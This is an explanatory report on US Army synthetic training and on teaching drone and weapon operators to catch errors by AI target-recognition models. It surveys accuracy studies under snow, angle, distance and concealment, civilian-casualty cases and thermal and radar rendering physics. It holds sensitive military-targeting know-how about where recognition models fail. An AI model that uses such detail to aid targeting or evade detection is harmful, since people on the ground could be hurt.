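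A link like this could give a recognition model pictures of constructive forces, which otherwise exist only as data. OneSAF would move the 1,000 trucks, the game engine would draw those in front of the drone's camera, and the model could process the picture. Its mistakes would then depend on smoke, distance and angle instead of a fixed rate. The pilot project did not establish that this works for a targeting model. Halldale reports the connection but gives no measure of how closely the pictures match a real sensor's, and game engine makers mostly care whether a scene looks right to people.

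### Live training

Live Training Systems has the most detailed independent test of any component. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes it in *Synthetic Training Environment Live Training Systems (STE-LTS)*. The Army's existing system uses lasers to simulate rifles and other direct-fire weapons, but leaves out many other weapons. The new system should eventually cover 12 types of engagement, introduced in three stages. The first stage adds hand grenades, Claymore mines, two sizes of mortar and the Stinger anti-aircraft missile.

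In February 2024 soldiers tried the first stage at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. DOT&E concluded that it could improve training, but every type of device had its own reliability or network failures, which together made the simulated combat less realistic. The office was particularly concerned that the devices simulate lethal effects accurately and in real time, so that soldiers learn how effective and dangerous the weapons are. If a simulated grenade rarely kills anyone, soldiers may learn to ignore grenades. The Army ran a follow-up test that August and planned more tests before fielding.

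Accounts of the fielding differ. In March 2025 NTSA, the training industry's association, reported that the head of the Army office said the office had fielded the first STE increment, which lets mortar units combine live and virtual training. DOT&E had given April to June 2026 as the date for even a limited fielding, and in a 2025 article Marino expected the Stinger trainer in fiscal year 2027. The Army may have been counting prototypes. In January 2026 it was still comparing three companies' devices for the second stage, which replaces the lasers and adds guided weapons. DOT&E gave no date for the third stage, which covers directed energy and cyber weapons.

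The Stinger trainer can send a simulated identification signal to aircraft that carry the right instruments. If an instructor could switch off a friendly aircraft's reply, a gunner could practise for the situation that the Tornado's attackers faced in 2003, though Marino doesn't mention such a feature.

The Army is also considering a recognition model for the training equipment itself. Bahbaz told Marino in 2025 that object detection might replace the lasers, with software determining from an image whether a shot would have hit. That could remove some of the limits of lasers, but the model's errors would affect what trainees learn. If it often failed to detect soldiers in camouflage, shots at them wouldn't count, and trainees would learn to treat camouflage as protection against bullets.

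### Training inside the real equipment

In 2026 the Army began moving away from separate simulators. Amit Kapadia, a chief engineer in the Army's simulation office, said at a conference that April that commanders want training "embedded in the cockpit, embedded within the ground platform". *Army Moving Toward 'Embedded Training' to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises* (Magnuson, 2026) reports that embedded training would involve links to command and sensor systems, and that the Army was still working out how to do it. For a new assault helicopter, for example, the trainers would need digital models of the avionics. PEO STRI's briefing also lists the next Abrams tank and the Bradley's planned successor.

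Embedded training could suit the operator of a learned weapon better than any replica console, because the real console already has the fielded recognition model installed. If the training system feeds simulated images into the model, the model processes them and makes its own errors. Adding labelled rectangles at the display bypasses the model, so developers have to simulate its errors. Engineers might prefer this second method because it needs no rendered imagery and little computing power. With either method, they must ensure that a simulated tank can't trigger a real fire order.

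PEO STRI also planned to build the STE's software in close coordination with Next Generation Command and Control, the command system that the 4th Infantry Division tried out. Some of that connection now exists. Bahbaz said that his teams had put simulation software in the Army's cloud for a training rotation and exchanged data with modern command systems within three months. But in 2026 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor a full life-cycle cost estimate for the new command system. The Army tentatively hopes to field it across the service by 2032, and any delay could also hold up training that depends on it.

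The Army reorganised its simulation office during this work. PEO STRI became CPE STRI in late 2025, then became the Capability Program Executive Simulation, Training, Test and Threat (CPE ST3) in February 2026. In March, CPE ST3 merged two project offices into one for simulation (CPE ST3, 2026). Magnuson (2026) reports in *Army Rebrands its Training, Simulation Acquisition Office* that CPE ST3 now belongs to the Army's command-and-control portfolio. In August, the Army moved control of the office for virtual training systems to a different portfolio (Halldale, *US Army Realigns Virtual Training Office Under Reform*, 2026).

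Merging training and testing may help. Brigadier General Christine Beeler, who heads CPE ST3, told the conference that both need the same instruments and that the Army now tests equipment during exercises. Testers who record a model's mistakes in an exercise could pass them to the people who write the next exercise, which the Patriot's testers never did.

### Whether the STE represents a recognition model's errors

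None of the public STE documents described above mentions a component that reproduces a recognition model's errors. DOT&E's list of engagement types includes "guided and autonomous weapons", but the report discusses how to simulate weapons' effects on targets, not how weapons choose targets. The August 2026 draft includes "hardware-in-the-loop integration", which connects physical equipment to the simulation but need not involve a recognition model. PEO STRI wants AI for decision-making, for the behaviour of simulated forces and for after-action reviews. Those uses would make exercises cheaper or the enemy less predictable, but wouldn't teach operators when to doubt a recognition model's label.

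This finding applies only to public documents. The U.S. Army's *Synthetic Training Environment (STE) Reconfigurable Virtual Collective Trainer (RVCT)* (2025) notice restricts access to the draft statement of work and the capabilities briefing, either of which could contain such a requirement. The Army would also have good reason not to publish a list of the conditions in which its targeting models fail.

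One of the priority projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Ender's Foundry, is for AI-enabled simulation, with faster feedback between simulation, development and operations. The project's short public description is about keeping ahead of adversaries that use AI and doesn't mention training operators to catch a model's mistakes.

Military aviation has a more developed example in the Joint Simulation Environment, which began as a government simulator for testing the F-35 fighter. It runs the aircraft's own mission software while pilots fly against simulated defences. If that software misjudges a simulated threat, the pilot sees an unscripted error. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has since asked companies for reconfigurable cockpits that work with this environment but don't depend on software specific to one aircraft. Central computers would host the virtual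 aircraft instead. That should make it easier to train many pilots together, and it need not reduce realism if the central computers still run the real mission software. If they run a simplified copy, it may not reproduce the real software's errors.

Real software can still give misleading results when its inputs are wrong. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for continuous validation of the simulations used in weapons testing, including statistical comparison of their predictions with physical test results. A comparable check for an Army drone trainer would be to film vehicles with the real camera, render the same vehicles in the simulator, and see whether the recognition model makes the same mistakes on both sets of images.

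## Deciding which machine errors operators must learn to catch

The course designer has to decide which of a model's mistakes to teach before engineers can compare its mistakes on real and rendered images. That decision should start from evidence about the fielded model. For each error, the designer should write down what triggers it, what the screen shows, what else the operator could check and how long they have to check it. "Poor in snow" is too vague to teach, but an instructor could build a lesson on a more specific entry. In an invented example, the model misses half the tanks in heavy snow, no rectangle appears on the screen, and the unit's ground radar still shows a moving vehicle.

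### How accurate fielded models are

The public accuracy figures are mostly for Maven, the American programme that has used AI since 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, and the figures for its early use conflict. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials. But Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong, in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

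Both figures could be true. If a model marks 80 of 100 vehicles and also draws boxes around 100 bushes and huts, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of the boxes the operator has to deal with are false.

According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The summary includes no figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear whether a person looking at the same picture could have corrected the model.

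These figures are now old. In 2026 the United States used Maven's software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, describes their accuracy as high in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but no current error rate for snow appears to be public.

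Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the NGA, calls the technology mature in *Sensing the Threat* and blames institutions for its slow adoption. Research tests from 2025 and 2026 support her where conditions resemble the training data, but accuracy still falls steeply outside those conditions. The researchers tested their own or public models, and a fielded model may have been trained on far more military imagery. Their results are therefore more useful for choosing which conditions to test than for setting a simulator's error rates.

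### Angle and distance

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental Air Force recognition model. The training images showed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then tested the model on images of several missiles, taken by a different sensor from almost directly overhead. The model was right about 25% of the time but signalled 90% confidence, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, the test can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the angle. An operator could have seen that the sensor was pointing almost straight down, but the confidence score would have given no warning.

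Radar tests isolate the effect of angle better. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to distinguish 40 civilian vehicle types in radar images, varying the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even small changes in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes.

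Distance can matter just as much. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on US Army thermal video of four vehicles at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. Its average precision, a score that falls when a model misses objects or marks things wrongly, was 99.6% at those distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometres. The 99.6% is probably too high, because the test frames came from the same one-minute recordings as the training frames. At 3 kilometres, the score fell unevenly, to 62% for the T-72 tank and 16% for the pickup truck. Operators can read the distance off a rangefinder, so for this model it would be easy to teach them to check every label beyond 2.5 kilometres.

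### Snow, heat and concealment

Snow and rain can reduce an image classifier's accuracy more than a large obstacle does. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered parts of photographs of 18 military vehicle types with artificial obstructions. When about 80% of the picture was covered, one model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with broad vertical bars and by 60 with streaks of rain. Rain over 20% of the picture shifted some of another model's attention from the vehicle to the background.

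Extra training on military vehicles made one model's accuracy drop more abruptly in snow. Retraining only its final layer raised accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the average over all amounts of snow works out at about 32%, against 30% before. Operators who get used to the better model on clear days will trust it more, so their trust can fall further when it snows. The snow was simulated with small grey dots, so these numbers may not match a real snowfall.

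*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested public detectors that had not been trained on military data, using real footage with rain, snow and vehicles partly hidden by trees. The best scored 29% average precision, although it only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. On a stricter version of the score, no model exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air. Some scores were low because models left the gun barrel out of the bounding box, which would hardly matter to an operator. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test can't isolate the effect of snow.

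When trees hide part of a vehicle, the rectangle marking it on the operator's screen may come and go, or never appear. Fresh wheel tracks leading into the trees would be a reason to keep looking.

Thermal cameras are also limited by thermal crossover, when a target and its background reach the same temperature and the target fades from the picture. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, found that even their best model missed over 40% of drones. It missed more during crossover, against cluttered urban backgrounds and when the drone was very small. Looking harder at the thermal picture won't help an operator during crossover, because the drone has faded for them too. They can watch for known parked vehicles fading, which warns of crossover, and switch to radar or a daylight camera.

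Adding a thermal camera doesn't always prevent detection errors. In *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025), a model that combined ordinary and thermal images still missed distant objects that matched the background, and mistook other warm shapes for people.

### Unknown vehicles and familiar backgrounds

A conventional recognition model can only give labels that engineers trained it to give, so it will either miss a new type of vehicle or mislabel it. Shaya tested a milder version of this problem by training a network on images of thirty vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only one of those angles, then testing it at the other angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network labelled the ten types correctly only 9% of the time and mistook them for one of the thirty in nearly 90% of their images. It labelled the thirty correctly 69% of the time, so it would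 have seemed to an operator to be working well enough.

Targeting also needs more specific labels than general surveillance. Pierson notes that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Even a correct label doesn't show whose tank it is. The NGA's director told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data.

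Models also learn to rely on the background. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. It reached 96.8% accuracy on unseen images with those backgrounds, but only 22.8% on factory, urban and woodland scenes. With the vehicles blanked out, the network was still 75.6% accurate on the training scenes, so it could get most of them right from the ground alone. Blanking out the background rather than the vehicles raised accuracy on the new scenes only to 30.8%, so the background explains only part of the fall.

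In all these cases, operators' best clue is that the place they are flying over differs from the places where engineers collected the training data. Operators can notice the difference only if someone has told them what those places were.

### Flickering labels and lost tracks

Some errors are visible on the screen. In *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, Kim and An (2025) describe how low contrast at night leads thermal detectors to draw duplicate boxes around one object and confuse one class with another. An operator who sees "truck" and "tank" on the same vehicle knows at least one label is wrong.

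Flicker is a weaker clue to error. In the Army's virtual-reality checkpoint experiment, the researchers made every highlight jitter four times a second, whether it marked the approaching soldier or a civilian, so jitter did not help distinguish right highlights from wrong ones. A designer should therefore check the fielded model's logs to see whether its wrong labels are less stable than its right ones.

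Tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, can also assign one vehicle's identity to another. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) lists concealment and abrupt camera movement among the difficulties. An operator might approve an attack on truck 14, which then passes behind a barn as a farmer's truck comes out. If the software gives the number 14 to the farmer's truck, the approval may move with it. The operator can catch this error by rechecking colour, load and direction whenever a tracked vehicle has been out of sight.

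### Errors no operator could catch

An operator can catch a model's error only if they can get evidence that doesn't depend on the model before the shot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI software in a 2025 Air Force exercise sometimes proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The mistake was in choosing a weapon, not in recognising a target, but anyone with a weather report could have caught it.

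Sometimes people miss errors they could have caught because nobody checks the available evidence. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes the 2026 strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Iran, which followed the use of data from before the school opened a decade earlier. Nobody checked the latest satellite images. American doctrine includes an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. The staff preparing the target list were best placed to catch the error, so the lesson belongs in their course more than in the drone operator's.

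The crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 had no identification reply, no direct link to headquarters and at most a minute to act. A battery with working communications might have caught the same false symbol. Designers therefore need to judge whether a crew could catch each error with the equipment and time it will actually have.

Sometimes operators cannot catch the objects a model misses because there is too much imagery to review. CSIS quotes a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from one company's satellites. Pierson recommends that machines search first and that people scan by hand only in exceptional cases. That may be the only practical way to handle so many images, but if the model misses a launcher, probably no person will see the image.

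Training operators can't fix errors of this kind, so engineers and commanders have to. Shaya suggests that software compare the sensor's angle with the angles in the training data and pass the image to an analyst when they differ greatly. Larry Lewis, an analyst whom Brookings quotes, recommends "tactical patience," in which commanders can let an uncrewed machine wait or move closer because its loss would kill no one. The extra time may let operators catch an error they otherwise couldn't.

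Rules for operators help less when they depend on a label the computer may have got wrong. Brookings reports that Patriot crews must now engage aircraft in manual mode but typically engage anti-radiation missiles in automatic. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the rule for aircraft would not have protected it.

### Ranking the errors that remain

A course designer needs to know how much harm could be prevented by training operators to catch each machine error. One estimate multiplies how often the error occurs by the harm it does each time and by how much training raises the share that operators catch. Safety engineers often rank failures differently, by multiplying scores for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection. Their method suits people redesigning a weapon, but it moves errors that nobody can catch towards the top of the list.

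All the numbers in this example are invented, and harm is in arbitrary points.

| Error | Times per 1,000 flights | Harm each time | Caught before training | Caught after training | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus labelled "tank" from directly above | 10 | 100 | 20% | 60% | 400 |
| Tank missed in snow | 40 | 10 | 10% | 30% | 80 |
| Two boxes on one truck | 200 | 1 | 90% | 95% | 10 |
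| Friendly vehicle labelled "enemy", no radio contact | 2 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The bus error scores 10 × 100 × 0.4 = 400, so it comes first in the course. The friendly-vehicle error causes the most harm, 1,000 points against 800 for uncaught bus errors, but training prevents none of it. Double boxes are common, but most operators already notice them.

The ranking depends on how much worse commanders judge one outcome to be than another, and on the share of errors that trained operators catch, which is unknown until someone measures it. If training raised the share of buses caught from 20% to only 25%, it would prevent 50 points of harm, and missed tanks would rank first. The course should also cover conditions in which the model is dependable, so that operators learn to rely on it as much as its performance warrants.

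### Where the evidence comes from

Developmental tests, which engineers run while building a system, are the best source of information on what triggers an error because engineers can change one condition at a time. However, these tests are poor at finding rare errors. If an error occurs in 2 of every 1,000 trials, testers need about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Operational tests, in which soldiers run the system in realistic conditions, can also show which errors people fail to catch. A National Academies study of AI testing in the Air Force concluded that how much testing is enough depends as much on the end user as on the developers and testers. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the Army should study soldiers' use of AI at its combat training centres, because civilian experiments can't reproduce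 extreme fatigue and danger. A tired crew may miss errors that a rested crew would catch, which would change the ranking.

Field logs cover the conditions that units actually meet, but they can be misleading. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A log would record three confirmed labels, whether or not he had checked them. Logs also have no entries for missed objects. Someone has to compare a sample of the logs with later imagery or reports from the ground to find out what was there.

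Red teams, which try to make the system fail, can find errors that ordinary tests miss, including ones an enemy might cause deliberately. They can show that an error is possible, but not how often it will happen, because they go looking for failures.

### What secrecy keeps from the course designer

The designer may not be allowed to see much of this evidence. Kraus notes that Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests and that its budget is classified. Pierson writes that classification routinely keeps even developers from the data they need to retrain their models. Only members of the European consortium behind the footage from France and Norway can use it. Suppliers may also treat their training data and failed tests as trade secrets.

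Without access to the supplier's data, a designer can't look up which angles, distances and vehicle types the training data covered, or whether the confidence scores match real accuracy. A security clearance solves part of the problem, and the buyer can require the supplier by contract to hand over error rates for each condition. A designer who can run the model but not see its data can still film known vehicles at measured distances and count the model's mistakes, but this takes time and must be repeated for each new version.

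The finished course is sensitive too. Instructors could show operators a failure without giving its rate, which would reveal less if the material leaked. But if operators see the model miss a tank in snow and don't know whether that happens one time in three or one in fifty, they can only guess how far to trust a screen that shows no targets.

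## Rendering what the weapon's sensor would see

To practise on a tank that fades into the snow, or on a bus that looks like a tank from above, an operator needs images of them. Real recordings seldom show the right vehicle at the right angle, hour and temperature, so a simulator usually has to compute the images. These only have to convince the trainee if the exercise designer scripts the machine's errors, but if the fielded recognition model processes them, its labels may depend on details that no trainee would notice.

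### How software computes a thermal picture

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which every surface emits according to its temperature. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image therefore depends on sunlight, contact and heat flow over the previous minutes or hours.

The software starts with a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, made of small flat pieces. An engineer gives each piece a thickness, a density, a capacity to store heat and a figure for how much sunlight it absorbs. Each also has an emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the radiation the piece emits with that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Emissivity is high for matt paint and low for polished metal.

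The program then steps through the day and works out how each surface warms and cools. Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis*, give the heat balance in roughly this form:

C × ρ × d × (dT/dt) = Q_internal + Q_sun + Q_surroundings + Q_air

Here T is the surface temperature, and C, ρ and d are the heat capacity, density and depth of the layer that warms up. The terms on the right are the heat flowing in from the engine, the sun, the surroundings and the air, and each is negative when heat flows out. Thick armour has a large d, so it stays warm long after sunset, while a thin mudguard soon cools.

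Once the program has the temperatures, it computes the radiation leaving each surface. Jungerman and colleagues use this equation:

L = ε × U(T) + (1 − ε) × L_in

The first term is the radiation the surface emits, where ε is its emissivity and U(T) is what a perfect emitter at the same temperature would send to the camera. The second is the part of L_in that the surface reflects, where L_in is the infrared radiation arriving from its surroundings. Polished metal looks cold outdoors because it mostly reflects cooler surroundings.

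The air between a vehicle and a thermal camera absorbs some of the vehicle's radiation and adds some of its own. Programs such as MODTRAN, which the US Air Force developed with the company Spectral Sciences, calculate both effects from the humidity, gases and haze along the path. If the air transmits 60% of the radiation, a truck 5 °C warmer than the road appears only about 3 °C warmer.

The lens then blurs the image slightly. In an uncooled camera, each pixel is a tiny membrane that takes several milliseconds to warm up or cool down, so hot moving objects leave a smear. Real detectors also add random noise, a faint fixed pattern and a slow drift. Jungerman and colleagues' simulator reproduces the smear but not the noise, pattern or drift.

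Finally, the camera's electronics convert the detector's readings into the 256 brightness levels of ordinary video. Automatic gain control sets which readings become black and which become white. A fire in one corner can use up most of the range and leave a tank and the field behind it nearly the same grey. Compression then removes fine detail. Developers need to know where in this chain the fielded model gets its images. If the model runs on the drone and gets its images before compression, the simulator should give it uncompressed frames and show the operator compressed ones.

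### A tank parked at dusk

Small errors in these inputs can reverse the contrast between a vehicle and its background. Suppose a drone looks down on a parked tank under a clear evening sky. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tank's deck is at 18 °C and reflects a sky that radiates like a surface at −20 °C. The ground looks to the camera like a perfect emitter at 15 °C.

With an emissivity of 0.95, the tank's deck appears to be at 16.4 °C, slightly brighter than the ground. If the materials database lists 0.85 instead, the deck appears to be at 13.2 °C, darker than the ground. At about 0.9 it almost disappears. A deck with lower emissivity would also cool more slowly, which would offset part of the error. The simulator would still show the tank going through thermal crossover in the evening, but at the wrong time, so operators would learn the wrong time to distrust the thermal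 picture.

A tank's recent engine use can change how it looks to a thermal sensor. If a steel plate 10 millimetres thick above the engine is 40 °C warmer than the air when the driver switches off, it will still be about 12 °C warmer after an hour in a light wind of 2 metres per second, and about 23 °C warmer in still air. These figures count only heat lost to the air, calculated with a standard formula used in *Improving MuSES EO/IR target and background scene simulation accuracy*, by Packard, Datema and colleagues. Each square metre loses 5.7 + 3.8u watts for every degree of difference, where u is the wind speed in metres per second. If the scenario file lists the tank as parked all day, the simulated tank won't have this hot patch. A model that learned to recognise tanks with warm engines might label the real tank correctly and miss the simulated one.

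Packard and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that sells the MuSES heat software, measured how much the wind affects predicted surface temperatures. They put two barrels, one empty and one full of water, behind concrete walls and recorded their surface temperatures for 15 hours. With the same wind applied everywhere, the software underestimated the temperature of the empty barrel's top by up to 7 °C, because the air behind the walls was moving at little more than a tenth of its speed in the open. A simplified airflow model cut the largest error for the barrel's top to about 1 °C once the simulation had settled, but it made the predictions for the south-facing sides worse.

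A tank behind a barn is sheltered in much the same way, and an error of 7 °C would be large enough to hide the contrast in the dusk example. The test compared temperatures rather than finished images, so it left out any further errors from the atmosphere and the camera.

### Why a convincing picture may be wrong for the model

People recognise a tank by its outline, its gun and where it stands, and they readily accept a rendered hull that is too smooth. A recognition model may also have learned to use fine texture, noise or the background.

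In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), Liiv, Soodla and colleagues measured some of these differences. They made 20,000 infrared-like pictures by placing 3D models of small drones in front of AI-generated backgrounds, then compared them with real thermal images. Edge strength varied more than four times as much on real drones, which heat unevenly, as on the rendered ones, which glowed almost uniformly. The generated backgrounds had more detail than real landscapes, which fade towards an even grey as their temperatures converge. The synthetic pictures also lacked the uneven spread of brightness values that automatic gain control seems to produce.

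Noise was easier to imitate, and adding it artificially brought the texture of the rendered pictures close to that of the real ones. But most detectors trained only on rendered pictures did worse than the same detectors trained on just 100 real images.

The researchers also made the drones brighter against dark backgrounds to keep them visible. This is reasonable for teaching a detector the shape of a drone, but in a simulator for training operators it would remove thermal crossover, one of the failures the operator needs to practise handling.

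Copying the same objects also limits what the operator learns. If all twenty T-72s in an exercise come from one file, they have the same dents and boxes on the hull, so the model may recognise all of them or miss all of them. Either way, the operator learns how the model handles one vehicle, not T-72s in general. Repeated ground textures can likewise produce the same false label in every field.

Leaving clutter out of a simulated scene makes the model look more accurate than it is. Real farmland has sun-warmed rocks, water tanks and broken machinery that a model may label as vehicles. If an artist omits these objects because they seem unimportant, many of those false labels won't appear in the simulator.

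### Daylight video and radar

Daylight video is easier to render than thermal imagery because the camera records reflected light. The software needs the position of the sun, the shadows, the haze and the colour of each surface, but not whether a vehicle's engine ran an hour ago. Game engines already do most of this well. Developers still have to add the camera's faults, such as motion blur, noise in poor light and bright areas that turn solid white.

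In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving antenna on an aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it. The bright points are mostly corners where metal surfaces meet and send the pulse straight back. Opening a hatch or turning the turret can move them.

The French defence ministry's simulator, MOCEM, searches a three-dimensional model for such corners. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) used vehicle models from the internet, gave them generic materials and deliberately did not reproduce the surroundings, which would be unknown in a real operation. Two ordinary computers took two weeks to produce the images. A trainer would therefore have to prepare radar images in advance, but this is less of a drawback than it would be for video because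 analysts usually study SAR images one at a time.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has published SAMPLE, a set of about 1,300 pairs of simulated and measured radar images. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simulated ground is a uniform rough surface, so its graininess and stray echoes differ noticeably from the measured ones. This difference could change the labels a model assigns, since Shaya's network classified most of its training scenes correctly from the ground alone. The vehicles in SAMPLE match better because its makers had detailed information about the measured vehicles. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that such information is unlikely to be available in an operation, where real vehicles may differ significantly from the simulated ones.

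### Four ways to build the scene

| Method | What it captures well | What it tends to get wrong | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine with assigned temperatures | shape, movement, changing viewpoints | heat left by earlier sun or engine use | real time |
| Physics-based heat code | sun, wind, materials, engine heat | anything with poorly known inputs | hours or days of preparation |
| Reconstruction from thermal recordings | real surfaces and clutter | conditions that nobody recorded | slow to build, fast to display |
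| AI conversion of colour photographs | real layouts and clutter | which objects are actually warm | usually prepared in advance |

Game engines render images fast enough for training, but only by simplifying the heat calculation. *Stonefish* (2025), which describes a simulator for marine robots, explains that a full calculation isn't feasible in real time, so the simulator assumes that every surface has reached a steady temperature. That assumption doesn't hold for a tank deck still cooling after a drive.

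Physics-based codes can follow the cooling, but they run slowly. Packard and colleagues needed about a day on standard hardware to simulate the barrels with their simplified airflow. They estimate that a full airflow calculation would take at least a week on a cluster of 500 processors. Developers can compute temperatures overnight and let a game engine look them up during the exercise. That works for parked vehicles and buildings, but if a trainee's decision makes a truck drive off or catch fire, the stored temperatures no longer apply.

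Reconstruction starts from recordings of a real place. The most common recent technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft-edged blobs and adjusts them until the computed views match the recorded ones. The software can then quickly draw the scene from new angles. *Thermal3D-GS* (Chen, Shu and Bai, 2024) reports that in infrared, the atmosphere and the flow of heat cause floating specks and blurred edges in the rebuilt scenes. A trainee might ignore these specks, but a model looking for small drones might label one as a drone.

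Newer versions also predict how the scene cools. For *NTR-Gaussian*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) filmed four places from a drone at several times of night and trained a network to estimate how each surface loses heat. Their summary gives an error within 1 °C, but the average error ranged from 0.95 to 1.71 °C across the four scenes. In the dusk example, the tank looked only 1.4 °C warmer than the ground, so an error of that size could hide it. The method also covers only the night, when the sun adds no heat.

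*GTSM* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) goes further by learning the pattern of heating and cooling directly from the recordings, without information about the materials or heat sources. The method can also handle moving objects and predict temperatures beyond the end of the recording. However, the part that drives the prediction takes no new input after training, so it cannot respond if an instructor starts an engine or adds a cloud.

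Generative AI can turn ordinary colour photographs, which are plentiful, into infrared-like ones. But a colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine is warm. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same road or vehicle could come out relatively hot or cold depending on the random number that started the process. One of the methods tested even moved vehicles to different positions. The variety is useful for training a detector, and adding such images improved detection on real infrared footage. But an operator could see a bus that is warm in one exercise and cold in the next for no physical reason.

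A trainer with the model in the loop may work best if it combines reconstructed terrain, for the clutter, with vehicles whose temperatures come from a physics-based code. The match between the two would need checking, because a vehicle with sharper edges or less noise than the ground around it could be unusually easy for the model to find.

### The conditions that are hardest to render

Smoke and dust are difficult to render because they fill a volume instead of covering a surface. The software has to calculate how much radiation each part of the cloud absorbs, scatters and emits while the wind reshapes it. Jungerman and colleagues say their simulator can't directly reproduce such effects or complex weather, because it computes the scene first and applies the sensor's behaviour afterwards. A game engine can draw smoke that looks right in daylight, but the same cloud may be nearly transparent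 to a thermal camera, or glow if it is hot.

Rain affects several stages of the rendering calculation. It cools surfaces, alters what they reflect and weakens the signal as it passes through the air, while drops on the camera's window bend and blur parts of the image. Streaks drawn over a finished picture, like those in van Woerden and colleagues' tests, reproduce only some of these effects.

The shape and temperature of a damaged vehicle are both unknown. A tank that burned an hour ago may have a missing turret, bare metal where the paint was and a hot interior. The surroundings change too. DEVCOM Soldier Center's *Training and Simulation Portfolio Overview* (2026) describes the Army's terrain models as static and sets a target of updating them within three minutes of a change during an exercise, and ideally within ten seconds. With a three-minute delay, an operator who has twenty seconds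 to judge a label could be looking at a wall that has already collapsed. The update would also need to include the temperature of a new crater, as well as its shape.

Improvised camouflage is hard to model because nobody has measured the materials. Cut branches dry out, mud flakes off, and a blanket over an engine warms slowly from below. Manufactured nets are easier to model, and Packard and colleagues cite a 2012 validation of a MuSES model of one, along with tests on ships and on soldiers in the field. A good match for a standard net is weak evidence that a model would be accurate for a tarpaulin covered in straw.

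Some of the newest published checks cover much simpler scenes than these. Jungerman and colleagues filled a mug with hot tea and compared their thermal simulation with a real camera's images. Over four seconds, the average error was 7.6% of the mug's total change. This supports their treatment of heat in a small object indoors, but a simulation of a damaged truck on a dusty road would need its own measurements.

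Jamming a drone's video link can freeze the operator's picture or break it into blocks without affecting the image the camera forms. If the recognition model runs on the drone, it still receives clean frames, and the operator may see a correct label over a picture too broken to check it against. If the model runs on the ground, it receives the damaged frames as well. A simulator that only adds static to the operator's screen would reproduce the first case but not the second.

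## Running the fielded recognition model on rendered imagery

Putting the fielded recognition model in the loop only helps operators if the model treats rendered frames much as it would treat real ones.

### Connecting the simulator to the weapon's software

Engineers can feed in simulated data at several points. A projector can show the real camera an artificial thermal image. The simulator can instead replace the detector's raw readings, so that the weapon's software still applies its own gain control, or send finished frames straight to the model. Sending finished frames is usually simplest, but the simulator then has to imitate all the earlier processing, and a small mistake there can change the labels the model assigns.

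The simulator also has to supply the position, height and camera angle that a drone would report with each frame, because the weapon's software uses them to place labelled objects on the map. If those figures lag the picture by a fifth of a second while the drone flies at 20 metres per second, an object will appear about four metres from its true position. Operators may then blame the model for an error that the simulator caused.

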